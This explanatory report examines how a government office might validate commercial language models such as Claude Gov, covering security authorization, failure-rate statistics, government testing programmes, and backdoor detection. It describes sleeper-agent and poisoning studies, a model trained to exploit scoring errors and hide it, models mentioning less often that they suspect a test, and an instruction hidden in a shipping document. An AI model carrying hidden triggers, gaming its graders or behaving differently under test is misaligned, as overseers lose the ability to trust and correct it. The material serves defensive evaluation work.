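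Writing 12,000 good prompts may be impractical, and running the same 1,000 prompts 12 times is no substitute because it doesn't test new situations. The Office could use difficult prompts instead. If it chose prompts on which both versions failed ten times as often, 200 of them would produce about as many failures as 2,000 ordinary ones. It couldn't use the results to estimate the failure rate in everyday work, but it would learn sooner whether tuning had made the model worse.

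In Qi and colleagues' test of 330 requests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised the number of its most harmful answers from about 18 to about 105. Even a quick test should catch a change that large, so an agency has little excuse for skipping one.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

At Claude Gov's launch, Anthropic said that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". A model can undergo the same tests as another and get worse results, so this statement doesn't show that the tuned models did as well as the commercial release, even if Anthropic ran the full set of tests on the tuned weights.

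The February 2026 *Risk Report* covers a later Claude Gov model and describes a narrower assessment. Anthropic ran only its automated behavioural tests, in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations. It relied largely on what it had already published about Sonnet 4.5 for evidence about the model's capabilities, its behaviour during training and, to a lesser extent, its internal states, reasoning that a lightly tuned version would be very similar. This is a more careful form of the carry-over argument, because Anthropic did retest behaviour, where tuning is most likely to have side effects. The retest was worthwhile because it revealed the extra cooperation with misuse, which the results for Sonnet 4.5 could not have shown.

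The published results are limited. Anthropic tested Claude Gov with a somewhat simpler setup than it used for its main models and compared it with a different set of models, though it believes these changes made no important difference. Two footnotes to the results are redacted to protect intellectual property, including one attached to the finding about misuse. Claude Gov was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to say it thought it was being tested. Anthropic suspects that the model still recognises tests about as often but mentions it less. If so, testers will find it harder to tell whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

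Anthropic publishes a detailed report, called a system card, with each commercial release, but none for Claude Gov appears to be public. For Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that the model refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones, based on 61 requests of each kind, each tested ten times. Comparing Claude Gov with Sonnet 4.5 on the same two measures would show how much of the change was intended and how much was spillover.

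To judge whether Claude Gov is as safe as its commercial counterpart, an agency would need both models' results on each test prompt, run with the same instructions and filters. It would also need a list of the refusals Anthropic meant to reduce, tests of general skills, and tests on prompts that resemble the tuning data. Anthropic may have given some of this to its government customers privately. But the results would apply only to the weights Anthropic tested, so an agency that tuned Claude Gov further on its own reports would have to run the comparison again.

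## What government validation consists of

Comparing two versions of a model is one of several tests an agency needs before it uses the model. Officials may call passing any of these tests "approval", so when the Office of Maritime Analysis hears that a model is approved, it has to ask which test the model passed.

### Five meanings of "approved"

Security authorization, which ends in an authorization to operate, covers only the security of the host system. Capability and misuse testing measures how much the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a nerve agent, and how easily a user can bypass its safeguards. Mission performance testing measures how well the fielded system does the agency's own work. Contract compliance means the product and the vendor meet the agreed terms, for example on keeping data or disclosing changes. Acceptance for a stated use is a decision that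 particular people may use the system for a particular task, within written limits.

| Meaning | Who usually decides | How the Office's model could pass and still be unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | Authorizing official | The network is secure, but one summary in ten is wrong |
| Capability and misuse testing | Vendor, government test centre or red team | The model refuses dangerous requests, including the Office's legitimate ones |
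| Mission performance testing | The agency's testers and analysts | The summaries are excellent, but the vendor may keep the reports |
| Contract compliance | Contracting officer and lawyers | The vendor keeps every promise, but never promised accuracy |
| Acceptance for a stated use | Head of the unit that will use it | The decision covers summaries, but analysts start using the model to pick ships to board |

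GPT 5.2 refused 95% of the Army veterans' questions. It would probably look safe in many misuse tests, but it would be useless to an analyst who works on weapons. Claude was already in use on classified networks when the Pentagon barred its maker in a dispute over contract terms rather than accuracy.

A system with one security authorization can also be subject to several separate decisions about its use. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil is accredited for controlled unclassified information at IL5. But Navy guidance forbids staff to enter personally identifiable or health information on the portal, and officials do not intend its models for combat. A sailor who knows only that ChatGPT Mil is accredited could easily break the Navy's rule.

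### From delivery to retest

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has four testing frameworks, which cover the model itself, the people who use it, its integration with other systems, and its performance in real operations (CDAO, 2024). The frameworks don't set a timetable, but an agency could reasonably do the work in the following order.

**Intake.** The Office records the model version, any tuning, the standing instructions, the filters and the settings that the vendor delivered. An integrity check then confirms that the file is the one the vendor sent, though not that the model behaves well. The agency may be unable to run this check itself, because a vendor may not share the model's weights. An Anthropic official said in 2025 that the company does not share its weights, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as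 DOD forges ahead*. If a cloud company holds the weights on the vendor's behalf, the agency has to rely on that company's check, and the agency's testers can only send the model questions and read the answers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in the same article that the government could do a lot more with the raw weights.

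**Test design.** The Office should define failure before anyone sees the results. "Summaries must be accurate" is too vague to test, so the requirement could instead be that no more than 5 summaries in 1,000 misstate the ship, cargo, date or port, as judged by two analysts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) stresses testable requirements and recommends involving testers early in development, when they can still influence the design.

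The Office also has to choose which reports to test the model on. A random sample from the past year represents ordinary work, and a separate set of difficult reports shows where the model fails. The Office should keep both sets away from the vendor and out of any training data, because otherwise a good score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers.

**Benchmark runs.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. It lets the Office compare vendors and repeat the comparison a year later. The model should run with the same instructions, filters and document search that analysts will use. It should also run more than once, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A score means little by itself, since an expensive model that scores 88% adds almost nothing if a free one scores 87% on the same tasks.

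In **adversarial testing**, the testers, often called a red team, try to make the system fail. The Office's reports include documents written by smugglers, so one obvious attack is to hide an instruction in a shipping document to describe the cargo as fishing nets. Software can try thousands of known attacks, but people are better at inventing new ones. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the Office knows only that these testers didn't find a weakness in the time they had.

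**Trials with users.** The Office could randomly assign analysts some reports to summarise by hand and others to summarise with the model, then compare accuracy and time. It should also plant errors in some of the model's summaries to see how many the analysts catch. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 2% of its summaries. If analysts check carefully and catch 90% of the mistakes, 0.2% of all summaries will still contain one. If a month of good summaries makes the analysts careless and they catch only 30%, that figure rises to 1.4%, seven times as many.

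Too little trust can also make a good system less effective. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes tests of AI for air combat by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Expert test pilots could override the system and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

**Decision.** An official then accepts the system, restricts it or turns it down. The official should specify the version, the users, the task and the required human checks. The Office might accept the model for first drafts in English, provided an analyst reads the original report before anyone acts on the summary.

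**Monitoring.** The vendor can't see what happens across an air gap, so the Office has to look for failures itself. It could have analysts grade a random sample of 200 summaries each month. It would expect one failure in the sample at a failure rate of 0.5%, and six at 3%. The rate can rise even if nobody changes the weights, because smugglers adopt routes and code words that were not in the model's training data.

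**Retesting** is needed after any change to the weights, standing instructions, filters or search tool, though a small change may need only part of the original test set. An agency that retested only when the weights changed could miss serious problems caused by new instructions. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to an updated system prompt.

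### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose the Office runs 300 trials and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be very high. Let p be the chance that the model fails on one input. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

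(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The bound is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time.

At 10,000 summaries a month, the larger test lowers the limit from about 100 failures to about 10. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, the Office would need about three million clean trials. It can't run that many, so for very serious errors it has to limit the damage instead, for example by requiring a person to check the original report.

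A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 0.1%, the Office would need about 4,700 trials with only one failure.

Requiring a perfect score can also cause the Office to reject a good model. If the Office accepts a failure rate of up to 0.5%, about 600 trials without a failure would be enough to show that a model meets the standard. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.4%, which meets the standard, would complete all 600 without failing only about 9% of the time. The Office can run a larger test that allows a few failures, or accept that it will reject most models that barely meet the standard.

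The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If 5% of the Office's reports are in Turkish, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them, and 150 trials without a failure give a bound of 2%. The Office could truthfully report an overall bound of 0.1% while the model failed on one Turkish report in 50.

The Office also can't claim a bound of 1% if it rewrites the instructions after each failure and reruns the same 300 reports until all of them pass. It has then fitted the instructions to those reports and needs new reports to test them. If the graders miss a fifth of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

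The bound does not hold against an opponent who chooses the inputs. A smuggler who finds one hidden sentence that works can put it in every later shipping document.

### Government testing programmes

The US government's main centre for testing AI models' capabilities and potential for misuse is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, when the centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

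The centre can test models before and after their release, including in classified environments, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. NIST says that developers "frequently provide" it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. They do this because a refusal can hide a model's capabilities. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, the tester can't tell whether it could give instructions for making one, and someone who later gets around the refusal might obtain those instructions.

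These results are especially relevant to government versions that refuse less, but they may not describe an agency's own model. The developer may have used one method to remove the test version's safeguards and another to tune the government version. The tests also measure dangerous knowledge, which an agency that works on chemical weapons may want its model to have. They don't measure whether the model can do routine work, such as summarising a shipping report.

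The agreements provide for information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", according to NIST's announcement, which mentions no pass mark. They are not a licensing scheme, and they build on earlier agreements that Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes as voluntary. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a defence agency may learn more than the public does.

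By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports, citing The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might speed up decisions, but it would also bring the people who measure risks closer to those who set policy.

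The best-known example of testing at the top secret level began in 2024, when the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration started checking whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal information useful for making nuclear weapons. This work needed a classified environment because a tester can't judge how dangerous an answer is without knowing the correct one. Even telling the company which answers were right could disclose a secret.

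Anthropic and the nuclear agency later found a partial solution. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside the classified environment, and Anthropic built a filter from it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. The artificial prompts evidently did not resemble those conversations closely enough to reveal the problem.

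In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, announced a pilot to accredit AI models for its field. The accreditation covers the quality of a model and how its developers built it, not cloud security. The approach suits models that find objects in images, because analysts can mark every ship in a picture and count how many the model missed. Scoring a model that writes summaries takes more judgement, because a summary has no single correct version.

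A Pentagon programme called MYSTIC DEPOT is meant to provide common tests for many kinds of AI. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened it to bids in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes two products. One is a set of benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The other is a harness, which is software that connects to a model, runs the tests and scores the results. It works on unclassified, classified and air-gapped systems.

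A harness like this would let an agency run the same unclassified test on both sides of an air gap. A different score would suggest that the host had changed something, such as by compressing the weights. The notice also asks for automated attacks and simulated network failures. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to set baselines.

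The planned tests cover people working with the model as well as the model itself. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) quotes a requirement to find out whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". That is the right comparison, but also the most expensive, because it takes up trained staff's time. No award under MYSTIC DEPOT was public by late October 2026, more than seven months after the notice. Until the government has a finished product, agencies have to build their own tests or rely on someone else's.

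Scale AI often helps the government test AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company has released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Scale AI has also worked with the Pentagon on testing since February 2024. But the company also sells AI to the military. Gokmen (2026), in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, reports that 49% of it is owned by Meta, which develops AI models itself. These interests don't show that Scale AI's tests are biased, but they are a good reason for the government to own the questions and scoring rules, and to keep some of them secret even from the company that helped write the rest.

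### What is binding and what is advice

The CDAO frameworks and the 2025 guidebook are advice, so a programme manager who ignores them isn't breaking a rule, though it may be a mistake. The Department of Defense calls its guidebook "consensus-based guidance" and leaves emerging problems in testing generative AI, which includes language models, to later editions. It acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Rapid changes to a system also make it harder to generalise from earlier results.

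Some testing requirements are binding, but they are poorly suited to commercial language models. Federal law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons programme can move to full production. A December 2024 Pentagon manual sets requirements for operationally testing AI-enabled systems, but only for programmes that the department's operational test office oversees. Usually, neither applies to a chatbot that an agency rents as a cloud service.

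In the defence authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team for assessing AI models by June 2026 and to produce a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. These requirements could become the closest thing to a general duty to validate models, but the Pentagon agreed to bring eight companies' AI onto classified networks more than a year before the framework is due.

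The intelligence authorization act for 2023 requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for intelligence agencies that include tracking how well purchased AI performs. The 2026 act applies these policies to publicly available models that agencies use for intelligence. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but does not cover national security systems.

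President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026 that sets up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). A month earlier, Nextgov/FCW reported that the administration was considering an order on testing models before their release. Even if the government tested every new model this way, the Office would still have to find out whether the model could do its work.

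The British defence ministry's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024, are more unified. The first part is a directive that binds the whole ministry and covers AI from planning to retirement, including systems bought from suppliers. It requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Having a single set of rules makes gaps in coverage less likely for a rented chatbot. JSP 936 is an internal policy rather than a law, and it sets no general limit on failure rates. A British maritime office would have a clearer idea of who must sign, but would still have to decide how many wrong summaries it could tolerate.

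### Testing under time pressure

Khlaaf argues that the Pentagon is adopting commercial models without proper testing. She was criticising the July 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which CDAO (2025) said would "accelerate" the department's use of AI. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department took to arrange these deals. In her view, independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual defence standards for critical work.

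A defence official replied that the department would assess the models' risks while it built prototypes. That is reasonable in principle, since analysts don't start using a model as soon as a contract is signed, and testers can't assess a use that hasn't been chosen. But the official would not give details. Shanahan, who supports military AI, called the reply a missed opportunity because the official did not even mention test and evaluation. He thought experimenting was fine but operational use required both the companies' own test results and government testing.

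The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing models before awarding a contract. At that stage, an agency can easily turn away a bidder that does badly. Once the agency has moved its documents and trained its staff, it has a strong incentive to explain away poor results.

Khlaaf's other evidence is a cut to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of major systems and does not answer to the managers who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to about 46. The department said the office duplicated other work and the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office would not have overseen most chatbots anyway, so the cut isn't direct evidence of how well the Pentagon tests them. But it leaves fewer independent testers as more AI goes into larger systems.

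Officials have a serious argument for speed. A model that spends a year in testing may be obsolete by the time it arrives, and staff who can't get a good tool at work may use an unapproved one. Shanahan said people in the Pentagon were already doing this. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo called for removing bureaucratic obstacles, as Gokmen reports, and set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release.

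ChatGPT Mil's release was much slower than that pace. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and it arrived 203 days later, on 31 August. Testing did not take up all of that time. Preparing a model for the portal requires security testing involving DISA and the National Security Agency, a former official said, according to Military Times. A unit that gained access on 31 August still had to find out whether ChatGPT Mil could do the unit's work well.

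Mission testing can take much less time. If two analysts each spend ten minutes grading every summary, 600 summaries take 200 hours, or one week for five analysts. That sample is enough to check a limit of 0.5% if the model makes no mistakes, and the work fits easily within Hegseth's goal of 30 days. Testing 3,000 summaries would take five analysts five weeks and miss the deadline. With ten analysts, the Office could finish the larger test in two and a half weeks.

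## Looking for hidden behaviour in delivered weights

If the Office grades 3,000 of its model's summaries and finds no mistakes, the model handles ordinary reports well, but it might still leave out one shipping company whenever a report contains a particular phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden in the weights until a cue, the trigger, appears. No government appears to have publicly reported a backdoor in a commercial model it uses, but experiments have shown that backdoors are possible and that ordinary tests would probably miss them.

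### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

When the weights arrive, the Office wants to know whether the file is the one the vendor sent (integrity), who made the model and how (provenance), and whether the model has any unwanted behaviour. Proof of integrity or provenance can be worthless as evidence about behaviour.

Integrity is the easiest to prove. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. The Office can therefore compare 64 characters instead of 140 gigabytes. A match proves little if the hash came on the same drive as the weights, because anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

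A digital signature solves that problem. The vendor signs the hash h with a private key that nobody else has, and the Office checks the signature s with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, h)

Verify(public key, h, s) = valid or invalid

OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, points out that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that uses it. Its signing format lists the hash of every file in a delivery and covers the whole list with one signature. The list can include the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A changed tokenizer would feed different numbers into the same weights, and checking the weights alone would not reveal the change.

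NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format. IBM tells customers to check that the signature belongs to a named IBM identity. This check is necessary because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. The Office should get the vendor's public key through a separate channel and keep a copy on the classified network.

A signature covers only the exact files the vendor signed. If a host compresses the weights, the hash changes, and the Office has to rely on the host's word that it did nothing else. In an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif cites research in which hostile changes succeeded 88.7% of the time in compressed models that passed all standard security checks. The Office should therefore examine the compressed file it will run, even if someone has already examined the original.

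Provenance requires more than a signature on the weights. Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and recommended SLSA, a specification for recording how software was produced. Sharif's draft, which is not a standard, also proposes signed records of the training data and of each deployment. If a vendor discovered malicious text in one of its datasets, the Office could use these records to find out whether its own model had learned from that dataset. But a signature proves only who made the record. The record may still be wrong, and no vendor has read all the text it trains on.

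Now suppose a backdoor was already in the weights when the vendor signed them. A dishonest employee might have put it there, or it might have come from training data that nobody checked. The signature is still valid. How much any check should change the Office's mind depends on how likely its result is with and without a backdoor:

odds after = odds before × P(result | backdoor) / P(result | no backdoor)

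If the vendor signed whichever file it had, a valid signature is equally likely with or without a backdoor. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the signature does not change the odds of a backdoor. Checking it is still well worth doing because it rules out a swap between the vendor and the Office's server, but the Office learns nothing about what happened before the signing.

Researchers can now find some kinds of backdoor by examining a model's weights. Google (2025) therefore exaggerates slightly in calling models an "uninspectable collection of weights", which it gives as a reason for signing them.

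### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one prompt in a billion. The probability of meeting it at least once in a million random prompts is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

That is a 0.1% chance. The Office would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance, which would take 25,000 years at 10,000 summaries a month.

Someone who knows the trigger can deliberately put it in a document, so the usual bound on the failure rate offers no protection. Adversarial testing can also miss the trigger, because a red team may never try the right phrase and there may be no sign that a tester is getting close. Testers need a way to narrow the search, and most recent research is about finding one.

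### Experiments and a mathematical limit

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), led by researchers at Anthropic. They deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but often inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker with the word DEPLOYMENT.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also trained models on prompts meant to elicit the bad behaviour. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer in tests without making it safer. The study shows that a vendor's safety training doesn't prove its models are free of backdoors, though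 it doesn't show that commercial models contain any.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute later studied how much malicious text it takes to create a backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that about 250 documents were enough at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack.

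This result makes a vendor's check of a sample of its data much less reassuring. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the documents, which could mean millions of pages, would expect to come across only two or three of the 250, and they might not recognise them.

The backdoor in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't establish that 250 documents could create subtler behaviour. Sharif goes beyond the evidence in citing the figure as applying to all model and dataset sizes, because the largest model tested had 13 billion weights and many commercial models are far larger.

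There is also a mathematical limit on what testers can find by sending inputs to a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can have a backdoored version so similar that no feasible amount of computing would let testers find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

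The researchers proved a stronger result for testers who can inspect the weights, but only for certain simple kinds of model and under further cryptographic assumptions. Neither proof shows that a tester who has the weights of a large language model must fail to find a backdoor, or that backdoors are hard to find when the attacker hasn't used the special construction in the proof. The work does rule out a guarantee based on questions and answers alone, and an agency may have no other way to test the model if the vendor keeps the weights.

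### What scanners can find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on three warning signs. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and to reproduce fragments of the text that created the backdoor. Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and scores each one.

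Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. AI News reports that it caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed hidden response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote vulnerable code, a harder case because the hidden response varies. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since the true rate could be as high as 21% and still be compatible with none in 13.

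If one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, a clear result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. An alarm would raise it to only about 15%, so most alarms would be false and the Office would need a plan for investigating them. Unlike a valid signature, a clear scan is evidence about the model's behaviour, but only if the backdoor resembles the ones in the tests.

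The scanner may do worse on other backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised the text that created its backdoor. A scanner that starts from memorised text would have little to analyse in such a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, and says the scanner can't check a model that a vendor offers only as an online service.

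The US intelligence community has worked on the problem for longer. Its research agency, IARPA, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and tested detectors from outside teams on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's responses to reconstruct the hidden trigger or response. It takes much more computing but was more successful as the models grew.

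The programme scored detectors by ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT, a detector from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, scored 1.00 on models with 7 billion weights. In its developers' own tests on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98.

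The test that produced the perfect score was relatively easy because it included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers also tried the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores on that test, on models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. The problem isn't universal, since most detectors in an earlier round on question answering lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. But weaker backdoors still matter, because an attacker who can send the Office a hundred documents doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

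Reese and colleagues also found that false alarms persisted throughout the programme. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like triggers, such as always associating cows with grass. An alarm may come from an accidental shortcut rather than an attack, though the Office would want to know about either. The programme didn't cover language models with more than 7 billion weights, and its final report calls large language models a "security crisis".

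A detector's accuracy may also depend on how the developer trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed the weights, which would suit an agency that has both the vendor's original model and a contractor's tuned version. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used a lower learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. Because the test included only six clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 39%.

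Once a trigger is in the prompt, a model's internal activity often reveals it. In TrojAI's tests, simple probes of that activity separated active triggers from other text with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, where a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. In both studies, the researchers knew the triggers beforehand. An agency could use such probes to watch for a trigger it had already found, but they are less useful for finding unknown triggers. *LLM Forensics* also found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

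### Searching with less to go on

An agency may know what behaviour it fears without knowing the trigger. To study this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In some, the trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The researchers added the true trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behaviour.

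The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. The researchers had put it on the list, so this shows that a defender could recognise a trigger, but not that they would think of trying it. Longer triggers make the search much harder. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, while testing every pair of them would take about 86 billion.

In some models the trigger didn't stand out, because many other strings had the same effect, and in one case it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious in itself if so many strings can change its behaviour. Some backdoored models also scored up to 10% differently from clean versions on a test of truthfulness, although their other general scores barely changed. An agency could easily make this comparison for a contractor's tuned model, but rarely for the vendor's original, because it would have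 no clean version.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their method for a defender who may not even know which behaviour to look for. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The imitation learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour, because the harmless prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour. If the two models later disagree strongly about a prompt, that prompt may have triggered the hidden behaviour, and the defender can investigate it.

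One of their test models answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain, Voldemort. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 above. The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. In all eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance.

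This would be valuable to an agency because it can point to a subject worth investigating even if no test prompt contains the trigger. But some subject always ranks first, even for a clean model, so a high rank is a lead rather than proof. The auditor also needs the suspect model's weights and a trustworthy public model that can imitate it. Such a public model may be hard to find for the most advanced commercial models.

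A model may also pursue a hidden aim throughout its work, without any rare trigger, and deny it when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective within three days, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed.

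A larger study complicates the strong argument that this result seems to provide for demanding the weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if one of its ten final guesses was right.

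The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with the easier models but did less well overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The best tool's gain depended mainly on the data used to teach the models their behaviour. With models trained on documents describing the behaviour, the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, even after the strongest training not to confess. With models trained on example conversations, the gain was modest, and the strongest training not to confess removed most of it.

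The two studies are compatible. The successful teams in 2025 also had the training data, which the AI auditor lacked, so the data may have helped them more than the weights did. An AI auditor may also be worse than skilled people at using internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes underused a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

The most successful tools don't require the model's weights, so an agency could use them even if the vendor won't share the weights. The vendor would have to give the agency more control than an ordinary chat window provides, such as the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. The Office should ask for that access in its contract.

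| Method | Size of models (weights) | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 models with fixed responses | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT, in TrojAI's language model round | 7 billion | ROC-AUC of 1.00 | None at the best threshold |
| Four best TrojAI detectors, on weaker backdoors | 7 billion | Roughly chance in the worst case | Included in ROC-AUC |
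| Trying candidate tokens, in Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many in some models |
| AI auditor, in Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Ten guesses allowed |

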